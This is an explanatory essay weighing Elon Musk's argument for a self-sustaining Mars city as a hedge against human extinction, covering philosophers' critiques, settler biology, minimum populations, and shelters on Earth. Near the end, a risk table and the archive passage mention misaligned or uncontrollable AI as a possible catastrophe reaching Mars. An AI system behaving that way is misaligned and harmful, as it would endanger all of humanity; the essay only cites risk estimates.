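# Mars as insurance against human extinction: Elon Musk's argument and its critics

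## Musk's argument for a second self-sustaining planet

Elon Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, and for most of its history he has said that it exists to make humanity "multiplanetary". He wants a city on Mars that could survive without Earth, so that a disaster here would not cause human extinction. The idea is older than SpaceX, but Musk is the first person to commit a large company to it.

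An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. A plague that killed half the world would not meet this definition if the survivors rebuilt. People can respond to existential risks by making the disaster less likely, for instance by cutting nuclear arsenals, or by hedging, which means limiting the loss if the disaster happens anyway. One kind of hedge is a refuge, a place on or off Earth prepared so that some people survive a global catastrophe and can rebuild. Musk proposes a very demanding kind of refuge, a self-sustaining settlement that would survive and grow after supplies from Earth stopped for good. It would not make a war or an asteroid strike on Earth any less likely.

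### The premises

Musk presented his plan at an astronautics congress in Guadalajara, Mexico, in September 2016. The journal *New Space* printed a written version the following June, as Jenkins reported in *How Elon Musk Plans to Create a 'Self-Sustaining City' on Mars* (2017). Only a few lines of it argue for a second planet. In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, Musk writes that history will fork, and people will either stay on Earth forever and meet "some eventual extinction event" or spread to other planets. He adds that he has no "immediate doomsday prophecy". In engineering terms, Earth is a single point of failure, because almost everyone alive and nearly everything they know is in one place.

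Taken alone, this is a reason to leave Earth eventually, but not to hurry. Preventing disasters on Earth is also an obvious alternative. If astronomers, doctors and diplomats could spot and head off every threat, nobody would need a second planet. To justify one as insurance, Musk must also assume that some disasters can be neither foreseen nor stopped.

Musk's third claim is that the project is urgent because humans may lose the technical ability to leave Earth. They have been able to send machines to other planets for only a few decades, and a long war or an economic decline could end that ability while leaving most people alive. This claim is weaker and more believable than a forecast of extinction, since it requires only that the ability lapse for a century or two.

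Under Musk's last premise, the city succeeds only if it can survive after the resupply ships stop coming, for whatever reason. If the settlers would then die out, even slowly, the city doesn't insure humanity against extinction. Whatever closes the window for settling Mars would also stop the ships, so a half-built city would collapse along with the civilization it was meant to back up.

The test also separates Musk's plan from ordinary exploration. The Planetary Society's *A million people in 40 to 100 years* (2016) contrasted it with NASA's idea of an Antarctic-style base, where crews rotate in and out. Crews at such a base might do excellent science, but the base would not work as a hedge against extinction. Musk says a self-sustaining city needs at least a million people because the settlers would have to recreate an entire industrial base. In the 2017 paper, the ships carry the makings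 of everything "from iron foundries to pizza joints".

Musk bases his schedule on a target of a million settlers, which would take 10,000 flights at 100 people per ship. Earth and Mars line up for the journey only about every 26 months, so he wants a fleet of 1,000 or more ships that would leave together. Allowing time to build the fleet, he expects to need 20 to 50 of these departures, which would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship to a fully self-sustaining civilization.

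Most of the paper is about the price of a ticket to Mars. Musk estimates that an Apollo-style programme would cost around $10 billion per person, and he wants to cut that 50,000-fold, to the price of a median American house, then about $200,000. He expects somewhat more than half of the reduction (counting in powers of ten) to come from reusing the whole rocket, and the rest from refuelling in orbit, making methane and oxygen on Mars for the trip home, and choosing the right propellant. He thinks that a self-sustaining civilization would "almost certainly occur" at that price.

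That last step needs more support. Cheap tickets could affect whether people go to Mars, but we can infer much less from them about whether a million people, once there, could make their own medicines and microchips in a place with no breathable air.

### From Mars to the Moon, and to an archive

By 2026 the argument had become part of a pitch to investors. On 20 May SpaceX filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs," the company told prospective shareholders. The filing mentions Mars 63 times, according to TechNews' *提及火星 63 次，外媒：SpaceX 上市文件更像科幻小說* (2026). It also sets out an award of one billion shares for Musk, tied to a Mars colony of a million people. Outside shareholders could not easily vote the project down, because Musk's special shares carry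 ten votes each and leave him in control.

The share award uses the same figure of one million people as the 2017 paper, and it has the same weakness because it counts only population. A city of a million could still depend on cargo from Earth and would then fail the resupply test if the ships stopped.

In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars, because it could do so in under ten years, against twenty or more for Mars. The prospectus also put a Moon base before Mars, according to Associated Press' *Blast off* (2026). In 2017 Musk had argued that the Moon was a poor place for a civilization to grow because it was too small, had no atmosphere, had fewer resources than Mars, and had a day 28 Earth days long. Those drawbacks remain, but building on the Moon would be faster, and ships would not have to wait for the planets to line up every 26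 months. Someone who takes the closing window seriously could reasonably accept a worse site for an earlier start.

In December, Musk proposed a much smaller hedge, storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, as InternetUA reported in *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026). He was speaking to the American magazine *Tablet* for the first episode of its programme *God Coded*, and English-language coverage such as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) led with his remarks on religion. Amoussou (2026), in *Elon Musk imagine une stratégie pour préserver le savoir de l'humanité*, lists the dangers behind the storage proposal as world war, a major catastrophe and uncontrollable AI. Musk himself drew a comparison with Rome. After the empire fell, he said, western Europe forgot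 how to build things like aqueducts and stayed stuck for hundreds of years.

InternetUA objected that this simplifies the history, since crafts and engineering continued to develop elsewhere in Europe and beyond. The objection is fair. Rome is a decent example of a window closing in one region, but not of existential risk, because other people kept the knowledge going and Europe recovered.

The archive has no date or budget, and accounts differ on what it would consist of. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) reports that Musk described tiny text engraved on stone by laser, which would last for millennia without electricity, while InternetUA reported that he had not explained the medium. Retrieving the archive is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for it. InternetUA cites an engineering professor's estimate of more than $900,000 to put a tonne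 of equipment into space, which is not much for a library of everything. But an archive cannot keep anyone alive. It can only help survivors rebuild, and survivors who have forgotten how to build rockets cannot fetch engraved stones from the Moon. Copies buried on Earth would serve them better. Off-world copies make more sense if settlers are already there to read them.

### What philosophers have made of it

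Years before the prospectus, Musk told an interviewer that going to Mars was as urgent as lifting billions of people out of poverty (The Frailest Thing's *Elon Musk* reproduces the passage). He does little to defend such a ranking in his own writings, and some of the better defences have come from academic ethics.

One began as a reply to *The Economist*, which admired Musk's ambition in its editorial "For life, not for an afterlife" but dismissed his reason for it as "claptrap". It objected that extinction means killing everyone, which neither diseases nor wars do; that Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years; and that it would be ignoble for the best and brightest to flee risks that everyone else has to share.

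*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, answers them. The blogger concedes that natural extinction risk is probably no higher than one in a million per year, since the average mammal species lasts about a million years and humans are numerous, adaptable and spread out. (That still averages some 7,200 deaths a year, more than terrorism causes.) But the blogger puts the risk from human-made threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, far above one in a million per year. People can also design these threats to defeat existing defences, and they invent new ones much faster than new natural ones arise. Survivors of one disaster could also be badly exposed to the next.

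This supports Musk's case better than his own talk of an eventual extinction event, because it gives a reason to worry about this century. The same post also contains an argument for his premise about unforeseeable disasters. Most protective measures work against only one threat, as a vaccine stockpile does nothing about an asteroid, but a refuge can help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Mars also has the advantage of isolation, because the long voyage works as a quarantine and any weapon aimed at the settlers would have to cross interplanetary space.

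On whether leaving Earth is ignoble, the blogger compares Mars settlers to Japanese villagers who move their homes uphill, above the stones that mark how far past tsunamis reached. The blogger argues that leaving is shameful only if it means abandoning others, and that the first people on Mars would face more danger than the people who stayed. That seems right, at least for the early decades.

But the post defends the goal more than the plan. Practical Ethics acknowledges that refuges on Earth would cost little by comparison, that a Moon habitat would have nearly the same advantages as Mars, and that it is "somewhat unclear" whether space refuges give the best value for money. An appendix suggests that working out what to do about the long term may, for now, deserve priority over settling Mars.

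The philosopher Ian Stoner argued in 2017 that humans ought not to colonize Mars. His main principle is that invasive or destructive study of an object of scientific interest is permissible only if it does not threaten what makes the object valuable and no adequate gentler method exists. Colonization would break that principle. The obligation is pro tanto, meaning that a weightier consideration can override it, but Stoner held that nothing weighty enough was available. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb grants everything except this last step and argues that the survival of the human race is weighty enough.

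Gottlieb relies mainly on a thought experiment in which archaeologists find a previously unknown pyramid at Giza containing a vial of elixir that offers the best chance of curing cancer. Removing the vial would destroy the pyramid, and the cure would still cost billions of dollars to develop and may not work. Gottlieb expects most people to agree that destroying the pyramid is permissible. Cancer does not threaten the species, so he argues that if a chance at a cure outweighs preserving the pyramid, a chance at saving the species should outweigh leaving Mars undisturbed.

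Stoner had anticipated the survival argument and thought Mars was poor insurance. He wrote that a colony would not help against a nearby supernova, and that settlers would carry war and environmental destruction with them. That left large natural disasters confined to Earth, which he addressed by answering a quip that the science-fiction author Larry Niven credited to Arthur C. Clarke, that the dinosaurs died out because they had no space programme. Stoner replied that the asteroid "killed them because they lacked blankets". Since humans have blankets, he found it hard to imagine an impact that would kill everyone. He preferred to spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids, on seed banks and on better ways of preserving knowledge on Earth. His reply to the dinosaur line predates the SpaceX prospectus by nine years.

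Gottlieb has a good response on war. He argues that Martians might well fight wars, but a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars too, and a second planet fails as insurance only if both populations are destroyed. He is less convincing about bunkers. He says the fair comparison is between a space programme and a huge series of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, which makes the bunkers look about as extravagant as the rockets. But he does not explain why survivors of an impact would need to stay underground for anywhere near that long.

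He also argues that Mars might be worth settling even if it turned out to be a bad final home, because its water ice could supply fuel for journeys to somewhere better. In his second pyramid story, the sarcophagus holds only one essential ingredient of the cure, and he thinks destroying the pyramid would still be permissible. He warns against relying too heavily on this argument, since more distant targets are harder to reach.

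Gottlieb writes the phrase "best shot" into the story of the elixir, but Stoner disputes that Mars is anything like humanity's best shot. Gottlieb replies that detecting asteroids helps only against asteroids, and that Stoner bears the burden of proof because he wants to forbid colonization. That works as a reply to a prohibition, but it is much less help to somebody deciding how to spend a hundred billion dollars on human survival. That person has no reason to favour rockets by default just because Stoner hasn't proved his case. Gottlieb more or less accepts this, since he claims to show that settling Mars is permissible and treats whether it is obligatory as a further question.

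### Multiplying it out

None of these writers puts the argument into a formula, but a simple piece of bookkeeping makes it easier to see what they disagree about. Pick a period, say the next hundred years. Then:

Risk removed = p × (1 − f) × (1 − c) × q − a

- p is the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization on Earth for good.
- f is the share of that risk that falls before the settlement is self-sustaining.
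- c is the chance that the catastrophe also reaches Mars, which makes it a shared catastrophe.
- q is the chance that the settlement, left alone, then survives.
- a is the risk that the project itself adds.

*The Economist* objected that p is close to zero. Stoner's remark about carrying our wars with us implies that c is high or q is low.

Suppose p is 1%, f is 50%, c is 20%, q is 50% and a is zero. The settlement then removes 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, of risk, which lowers the chance of losing everything from 1% to 0.8%. These inputs are made up for illustration, but because the terms multiply, a bad value for any one of them is enough to make the reduction small. Practical Ethics estimates that a settled Mars would at least halve the total risk. That estimate assumes Mars is already settled, so f is zero, but with the c and q used here the reduction would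 still be only 40%.

Musk estimates that a settlement would take 40 to 100 years to become self-sustaining. If the risk is spread evenly over the century and the first ship left today, a settlement that took 40 years would miss 40% of the risk, and one that took 100 years would miss all of it. That puts f, the share of the risk a settlement would cover, between 0 and 60%, so 50% is near the hopeful end of his range.

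The switch to the Moon makes most sense as an attempt to lower f. If it cut f from 50% to 30% without changing c, the Moon city would be the better insurance as long as its chance of surviving alone was above roughly 36%, compared with 50% for Mars. But c probably would not stay the same, because a ship can carry an infection to the Moon in days and would need months to carry one to Mars.

Setting a at zero is also generous. In the worked case, 0.2 points of new danger from the project would cancel its whole benefit. The Practical Ethics blogger's list of hazards that did not exist a century ago includes methods for changing asteroids' orbits.

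## Whether a Mars settlement could survive without Earth

The worked example above set q, the chance that a settlement survives once cut off from Earth, at 50%. No experiment supports that number. The fullest case for a much lower one is *A City on Mars* (2023), by the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and her husband Zach, a cartoonist. Zach Weinersmith told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that they had watched SpaceX land its first reusable rockets, thought settlement might come soon, and originally planned a book on how to govern it. About two years into the research, they had so many doubts that they changed the book's thesis.

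The price of reaching orbit has fallen sharply, but the Weinersmiths think launch was only one bottleneck among many. Weinersmith estimates that the price fell by about three-quarters in ten years, after some 40 years without progress. Wismayer (2026), in *The Mars Delusion*, a critical essay for the magazine *Noema*, says it fell from $54,000 per kilogram in the shuttle era to around $1,500. According to a review in the magazine *Undark* (2023), the Weinersmiths consider rockets, power and minerals the easy part, and medicine, reproduction and ecology much harder.

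### Bodies and children

Astronauts on the International Space Station lose about 1% of their bone density a month, mainly in places like the hip, even though they exercise hard six days a week. Their muscles weaken, fluid moves from their legs to their heads, and many come home with worse eyesight. The longest single stay in space was 437 days, and a round trip to Mars would take two to three years.

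Nearly all of this evidence comes from people floating in orbit, as Weinersmith admits. Mars has 38% of Earth's gravity, which might be enough to prevent most of the damage, though research on mice hints that it might not be. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a feasibility study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, cites a mouse experiment in which the lowest gravity that preserved certain measures of muscle was 67% of Earth's. Turyshev warns against reading this as a threshold for humans. If Mars gravity proves too weak, settlers could spend time in a centrifuge, but matching Earth's gravity at a comfortable two turns a minute would take a radius of 224 metres.

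Researchers know less about radiation in deep space than in orbit, because space stations fly within Earth's magnetic field and the Apollo crews spent only weeks beyond it. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf argued in "Death on Mars", a 2020 column for *Scientific American*, that it would be hard to overstate the danger to people on the Martian surface. The simple remedy is to live under a thick layer of soil. To hold the dose from cosmic rays to 10 millisieverts a year (a few times what people typically get from natural sources on Earth), Turyshev calculates that settlers would need about 6.3 tonnes of cover per square metre, or roughly four metres of loose soil. For adults who stay indoors, radiation is therefore mostly a construction problem, but the effects of a lifetime of the remaining dose, especially on children, are still unknown.

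A self-sustaining Mars settlement, unlike a base, would have to replace its dead with its own births. A base can recruit healthy people between 30 and 60 who understand the risks and can go home. In a settlement, women would have to be able to carry babies to term, and the babies would have to grow normal bones and brains and become adults who could have healthy children themselves. However good its machines were, the settlement would die out within a lifetime if any of these steps failed.

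There is almost no evidence on any of them. Space agencies have flown quail eggs, rats, fish and geckos, but only in small, unrelated experiments. Some of the animals did fine, while others had deformities or stillbirths, and nobody knows whether gravity, radiation, stress or the air was the cause. Weinersmith would like to see rats live for several generations in a space-station module, and even that would only be a start. A startup called SpaceLife Origin announced in 2018 that it would arrange the first human birth in space by 2024. Its chief executive left the next year, citing ethical and safety concerns.

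Those concerns also apply to Musk's plan. Adults can consent to a dangerous life, but their children can't, and a young settlement would have little care to offer a child with serious disabilities. The Weinersmiths found three advocates of settlement who were willing to leave the problem to natural selection. In June 2026, weeks after SpaceX filed its prospectus, Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX’s Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* objected that colonization depends on an untested assumption that humans can reproduce and thrive on another planet.

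None of this shows that Mars gravity is harmful. If it is, a weighted vest might compensate, or researchers might find a drug that stops bone loss and is safe in pregnancy. Weinersmith accepts that AI could speed up the search for such a drug. But finding out whether a baby becomes a healthy adult takes about twenty years, and no amount of money or computing shortens that by much.

### Living indoors for good

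Terraforming Mars, which means giving it a thicker and warmer atmosphere, would make settlers' lives easier. Musk once suggested setting off explosives at the poles to turn frozen carbon dioxide into gas. The air on Mars has a pressure of about 6 millibars, compared with roughly 1,000 at sea level on Earth. In *Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars* (2018), the planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards estimate that vaporising all the known carbon dioxide ice at the poles would bring the total to less than 15 millibars. Strip-mining carbonate rock might plausibly add 12. The soil may hold another 40, but releasing it would mean heating the top 100 metres of the entire planet, which would take about 10,000 years.

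Jakosky and Edwards estimate that Mars could realistically supply at most about 20 millibars of carbon dioxide. That would warm the planet by less than 10°C, but stable liquid water requires about 60°C of warming and roughly 1,000 millibars of carbon dioxide. Most of the early atmosphere has escaped into space, so better mining equipment could not recover it.

More recent proposals avoid part of this problem. Ansari, Kite and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles*, modelled metal rods about 9 micrometres long that would let sunlight in and trap heat. Releasing 30 litres of them per second would warm Mars by 30°C or more and start to melt the ice. Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues (2026), in *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable*, distinguish this idea from the discredited carbon dioxide route but oppose it because it could erase a 4.5-billion-year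 record of the solar system's history.

The rods would warm the planet but would not give it breathable air. Below 62.7 millibars, water boils at body temperature, so anyone outdoors needs a pressure suit, and 20 millibars is only about a third of that. *Terraforming Mars* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that making enough oxygen to breathe would take at least 380 terawatts for a thousand years, about twenty times the power humanity now uses. Turyshev identifies no credible way to live in the open air without several centuries of planetary-scale industry, but considers large enclosed habitats plausible.

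A settlement can be self-sustaining under a roof, so this doesn't refute Musk. But settlers would depend on machines for breathable air and would have to run a sealed ecosystem, which people have hardly ever tried. The largest attempt was Biosphere 2, a 3.14-acre greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived for two years in the early 1990s. Oxygen ran low, partly because the concrete was absorbing carbon dioxide, and the organisers had to pump more in. The women lost about 10% of their body weight and the men about 18%. The crew spent most of their time producing food and split into two factions that were not on speaking terms. They also had electricity from the local grid, which settlers on Mars would not have.

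Weinersmith thinks people judge Biosphere 2 too harshly, because it more or less worked and a second or third run could have fixed many of the mistakes. He points out that at the same area per person, a million people would need a greenhouse twice the size of Singapore. That estimate is probably too high, since only half an acre was intensive farmland and much of the rest was a showpiece, though the farm left the crew hungry.

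A sealed habitat also needs spare capacity. Turyshev gives the example of a wastewater plant that fails for ten days in every 35. It has to treat 35 days of waste in 25 days of operation, so it must be able to handle at least 1.4 times the normal flow. Without that capacity, bigger tanks would only delay the overflow. Settlers would have to build extra capacity for air, power and food for the same reason. Engineers know how to do this, and the main question is how much it would add to the cost.

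### How many people it takes

Published estimates of the minimum population range from about a hundred to more than a million, largely because they use different criteria. Some are based on how many people it takes to avoid inbreeding, some on how many it takes to do all the work, and some on how many it takes to make every spare part.

Genetic estimates of the minimum population are far below Musk's million. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage lasting many generations and found that a starting crew of 98 could stay healthy. The anthropologist Cameron Smith preferred thousands. *World ships* (2020), a study of giant interstellar craft, attributes the difference to their aims. Marin and Beluffi wanted the smallest crew that could work, because every extra person adds mass, whereas Smith expected an isolated population to suffer a catastrophe sooner or later, with nobody nearby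 to replenish it. Smith's approach suits a refuge better. The astronomer Chris Impey's figure, cited in *Mars Colonization*, is at least 5,000.

The best-known estimate of the workforce comes from Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*. The model asks whether the settlers have enough hours in a Martian year to do everything that keeps them alive:

Sum over all activities of r ÷ n^α < 0.3125 × 16,487 hours

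- r is the number of hours a year that a person living alone would need for one activity, such as farming or making metal.
- n is the number of settlers.
- α measures how much sharing helps. At zero it doesn't help at all, and at one a hundred people each do a hundredth of the work.
- 16,487 is the number of hours in a Martian year, of which Salotti treats 31.25% as available for work.

By Salotti's calculation, a lone settler would need 5,640 hours a year to produce metal. Salotti gives metal an α, which measures how much sharing reduces each person's work, of 0.6, so with 110 settlers that falls to about 336 hours each. Health care has an α of 0.1 and falls only from 1,500 hours to about 940. Salotti calculates that 110 is the smallest number of settlers for whom the hours available exceed the hours required.

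The 31.25% figure appears to contain an error. Salotti multiplies 41.7%, the share of time people spend sleeping, eating and washing, by the three-quarters of the population counted as productive. Using the 58.3% left for work would give 43.75% and a smaller minimum. The uncertainty in α matters more than this error, because Salotti chose its values by judgement, and the range for metal production alone is plus or minus 3,800 hours.

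The settlers in the model also live simply. They start with a finished base, share one dome, and grow food in glass greenhouses without electric light. They have no computers or robots, but they make their own solar cells and spacesuits. They might accept three to five fewer years of life in exchange for windows, and they would take centuries to build a modern society. Salotti calls the result a rough estimate and leaves the chance of an accidental collapse to future simulations. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) gives an even smaller figure. In its model, every starting group of more than 50 stayed at ten people or more for 28 years, but shuttles bring supplies from Earth every year and a half, so the model describes a base that depends on Earth.

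An advocate could fairly say that a village of 110 would be enough, because insurance against extinction requires only survivors, and they don't need microchips if they can farm. That argument works well on Earth, where people lived for most of history with stone tools, but even the simplest life on Mars requires airtight buildings, pumps and spacesuits. If Salotti is right that people can make all of these without advanced industry, q could be fairly high for quite a small settlement. If not, the settlers need something close to a full industrial economy, and estimates of the population required for that reach a million.

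### The last few imports

Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and probably the best-known advocate of Mars settlement after Musk, has argued since 1990 that explorers should use Martian resources to supply themselves. In *Colonizing Mars*, published in The New Atlantis, he calls methane and oxygen the easiest rocket propellant to make on Mars. Settlers can produce both using carbon dioxide from the air and water from buried ice. He has also proposed making iron from the mineral hematite and glass from silicates.

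Weinersmith agrees that Mars has the right elements and calls it easily the best place in the solar system to settle after Earth. The Moon, where SpaceX now plans to build first, is poor in carbon, and its usable ice lies in a few dark craters at the poles and does not replenish. A city on the Moon would therefore be less likely than one on Mars to survive if supply ships stopped coming, which counts against building there first.

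Even with the necessary elements, a settlement would still need the industry to use them. According to 80,000 Hours, Weinersmith thinks a settlement able to outlast Earth would need on the order of a million people, and perhaps far more. He gives the example of advanced microchips, which take a global economy of billions of people and a great deal of water to make. A Martian business would also have no reason to make chips, because they are so light that one ship from Earth could carry an enormous number.

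This argument about incentives is stronger than it first looks. In Turyshev's model of a settlement with 1,000 residents, each resident needs about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment a year. At the same rate, a city of a million would need 1.8 million tonnes a year, or 36,000 shiploads of 50 tonnes. No plausible fleet could deliver that, so the city would have a strong incentive to make its own heavy goods, but it would still import chips, sensors and medicines. It could be 99% self-sufficient by weight and still fail when the ships stopped, because the goods it made couldn't substitute for those imports.

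A city cut off from Earth would last only until it ran out of an essential item. Each item would last for the usable stock divided by the yearly shortfall. If the city had ten years' worth of chips in storage and could make 80% of what it used, the stock would last 50 years. Stockpiling gives advocates a decent answer on chips, since a large supply would be cheap to ship, but it works less well for medicines, which expire. In either case, somebody would have to pay for stores and factories that make no commercial sense while ships are still arriving from Earth.

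Cheaper launches make a base easier to build. Turyshev finds that a base that would take nine years to equip at 3,000 tonnes a year would take about 13 once replacements for worn-out equipment are counted. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the base would never be fully equipped, because equipment would wear out as fast as it arrived. Local production also helps. A pilot plant could cut ten years of deliveries from 1,000 tonnes to 419, but making the 1,000 residents' equipment on site would raise their average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

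The other way to make the problem smaller is to send robots, which could build shelters before anyone arrived and do most of the work afterwards. The lowest figure the Weinersmiths found for an economically independent settlement was 100,000 people, from the engineer Casey Handmer, who assumed big advances in robotics. Weinersmith replies that if everyone has the equivalent of a hundred robot butlers, moving to Mars is an aesthetic choice for a rich civilization and no longer an urgent one. That works better against people who see Mars as a rugged frontier than against Musk, because a rich civilization can still be destroyed, and robots would make its backup easier to build. Weinersmith also concedes that Handmer was writing around 2018 and that he can't predict AI even five years ahead. The bigger difficulty is that robots need chips, so they reduce the number of workers a settlement needs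 but make it more dependent on the parts that are hardest to produce. The settlement would also have to trust the machines.

### Waiting, then going in large numbers

The Weinersmiths propose delaying settlement of Mars until the research is done, then sending a large number of people at once, since a small outpost would lack enough labour and industry for decades. With a budget like NASA's, they would study reproduction in a series of animals, starting with simple ones, and build many sealed ecosystems to find out which last. They would then combine the two lines of research on the Moon, perhaps by showing that goats can have healthy kids in a sealed greenhouse. They would also work on space law and on how to govern an outpost. Good results in the Moon's gravity, which is one-sixth of Earth's, would be encouraging for Mars, but bad ones would leave the question open because Mars has stronger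 gravity.

Turyshev is more optimistic about the engineering but sees a similar order of work. Given steady investment, Turyshev considers habitats that can recover from failures, pilot plants and experiments on partial gravity credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years. Developing broad industry would take decades more, and the point at which a population could carry on without Earth "cannot yet be dated".

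In the formula from the previous section, waiting raises q but also raises f, the share of the risk that falls before the settlement is ready. The Weinersmiths give this drawback little weight, since they doubt that Mars is useful insurance this century anyway. Suppose a crash programme could finish in 40 years, the low end of the range in Musk's 2017 paper, and a 30-year research phase would extend that to 70. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, 60% of it would fall after the crash programme finished, compared with 30% if the research came first. If the crash programme has a q of 50%, waiting can't do better, because even a q of 100% would only match it. If rushing means a q of 10%, waiting is better as long as research can raise q above 20%.

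The disagreement is therefore about how likely a settlement is to fail if it skips the research, and without any data on children, it is hard to defend a high estimate of its chances of success. Much of the research could also be done while SpaceX develops its rockets, so it need not delay a settlement. Weinersmith says that space agencies spend little on reproduction research and that, as far as he can tell, no billionaire is funding it.

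## Other catastrophes, and shelters on Earth as the alternative

Even a Mars city that could survive without Earth would help only in a disaster that ended civilization on Earth for good and did not affect Mars. If the damaged Earth were still easier to live on than Mars, a shelter on Earth could serve the same purpose for less money.

That last condition rules out many catastrophes. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known attempt to put numbers on existential risks. In *How can we save the world?* (2021), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that people will probably have the technology for a self-sustaining base on Mars within 100 years. But many of the disasters he studies wouldn't make Earth as uninhabitable as Mars already is, so people with that technology should be able to survive here, though perhaps in far smaller numbers.

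### Five disasters

SpaceX's prospectus cites the extinction of the dinosaurs, which died out after an asteroid about 10 kilometres across hit Earth. Ord says an asteroid this big hits about once every 100 million years. Astronomers have searched at least 99% of the sky for them, so he puts the chance of a hit in the next century at about 1 in 150 million. Such an impact might kill everyone on Earth. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, cites evidence that the dinosaur-era impact wiped out every land mammal heavier than five kilograms. A settlement on Mars would escape. But dust that blocked sunlight and ruined harvests would cause many of the deaths, and people on Earth with enough stored food could wait for the sky to clear, with breathable air and normal gravity.

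Ord considers supervolcanoes the largest known natural risk, mainly because the others are so unlikely. An eruption would also kill by darkening the sky. The most recent very large eruption, at Toba, was about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers thought it had nearly wiped out our species, but Ord says the evidence hasn't held up. Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, adds that many such eruptions in the last tens of millions of years did not kill off our ancestors. He admits that fewer people today can hunt or farm, but humanity now has grain stores and far better technology.

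Nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people but leave most of humanity alive at first. Beckstead cites a 1979 US government study of an all-out war, which estimated that 35 to 77% of Americans and 20 to 40% of Russians would die within 30 days. Extinction would require a famine afterwards that nobody survived. The closest thing to a weapon that would contaminate Earth for decades is the cobalt bomb, a hypothetical device for spreading radioactive cobalt. Beckstead found no public record that anyone has built one, and he doubts it could spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone. The cobalt has a half-life of about five years, so less than a seven-hundredth of it would remain after 50 years, whereas the radiation on Mars does not fade.

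Climate change is the weakest reason to leave Earth. Ord finds it hard to see how even 10°C of warming would destroy humanity, and burning carbon alone doesn't seem able to cause the runaway heating that scientists think happened on Venus. Zach Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that Mars would still be "a million times worse" than a badly warmed Earth. If the goal is to keep a small group of people alive, he would rather dig a hole or build a city underwater.

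Engineered pandemics are harder to dismiss. Beckstead doubts that even one of these would kill everyone, since there are more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, but he accepts that a determined attacker might reach them. The long voyage to Mars would work as a quarantine, but it would not stop someone from deliberately sending the pathogen there. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a group able to kill every human on Earth couldn't do that too.

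A pathogen that infects only humans would probably die out when it ran out of hosts, and then people could leave their shelters. One that survived in animals, soil or water might keep the open air deadly for generations. Even then, survivors on Earth would have an easier engineering problem than settlers on Mars, because they would need to filter air rather than make it. Nick D and Rob S (2019) point out in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?*, an essay for the blog Slate Star Codex, that survivors could also go out and recover machines and perhaps food, with careful sterilisation.

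But a commenter on Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars*, an essay in favour of settlement, argued that one careless resident could let the disease into a bunker on Earth and nobody would notice until too late. A Mars city wouldn't have this weakness, because nothing outside is infectious and residents would notice a leak at once. A persistent pathogen could therefore make Earth more dangerous than Mars, though not harder to live on. How much this favours Mars depends on whether people can keep a shelter sealed for decades.

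The same commenter also argued, in Musk's favour, that if everyone on Earth died, a colony could resettle the planet as long as it outlasted the disaster and could make a couple of trips back. It wouldn't have to be fully self-sustaining, and the commenter thought it might offer useful backup by 2050 or 2060. A city with 50 years' worth of spare parts could be enough, unless the pathogen was still present on Earth when the parts ran out.

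### What Ord's numbers imply

*The Precipice* gives a rough probability for each kind of existential catastrophe in the following hundred years, and puts the total risk at about 1 in 6. These are Ord's judgements as of 2020, and they cover collapses from which humanity never recovers as well as extinction. In a 2024 talk, he said the risk from climate change had since fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

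The table uses his 2020 figures in the formula for the risk a settlement removes. Half of the risk falls before the settlement is ready (f), and the settlement has a 50% chance of surviving alone (q). The values of c, the chance that the catastrophe also reaches Mars, are guesses.

| Catastrophe | Ord's estimate | c | Risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.0025 |
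| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 0.025 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Misaligned AI, if it always reaches Mars | 1 in 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Misaligned AI, if it reaches Mars half the time | 1 in 10 | 50% | 1.25 |

Excluding AI, the settlement removes about 0.7 percentage points of risk, nearly all of it from pandemics. If Mars would escape half of all AI catastrophes, the total rises to about 2 points, so beliefs about AI affect the result more than everything else in the table. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hardly affect it, since the settlement would remove a risk of only about 1 in 600 million.

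Ord also estimates a 1 in 30 risk from human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen, and Musk's premise about unforeseeable disasters belongs in this category. With c at 20%, these dangers would add another 0.67 points, but any value of c is hard to defend for an unknown danger. Beckstead expects unforeseen disasters to resemble the known ones, most of which would do either too much damage for a refuge to survive or too little for one to be needed.

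The table overstates the benefit of a Mars settlement in one respect, because it counts every catastrophe the settlement would survive, including those that a shelter on Earth would also survive.

### Shelters at home

A shelter on Earth could be ready much sooner. If it took ten years to build, it would miss only 10% of the century's risk. To match Mars on engineered pandemics, it would then need to keep people alive through just 22% of them.

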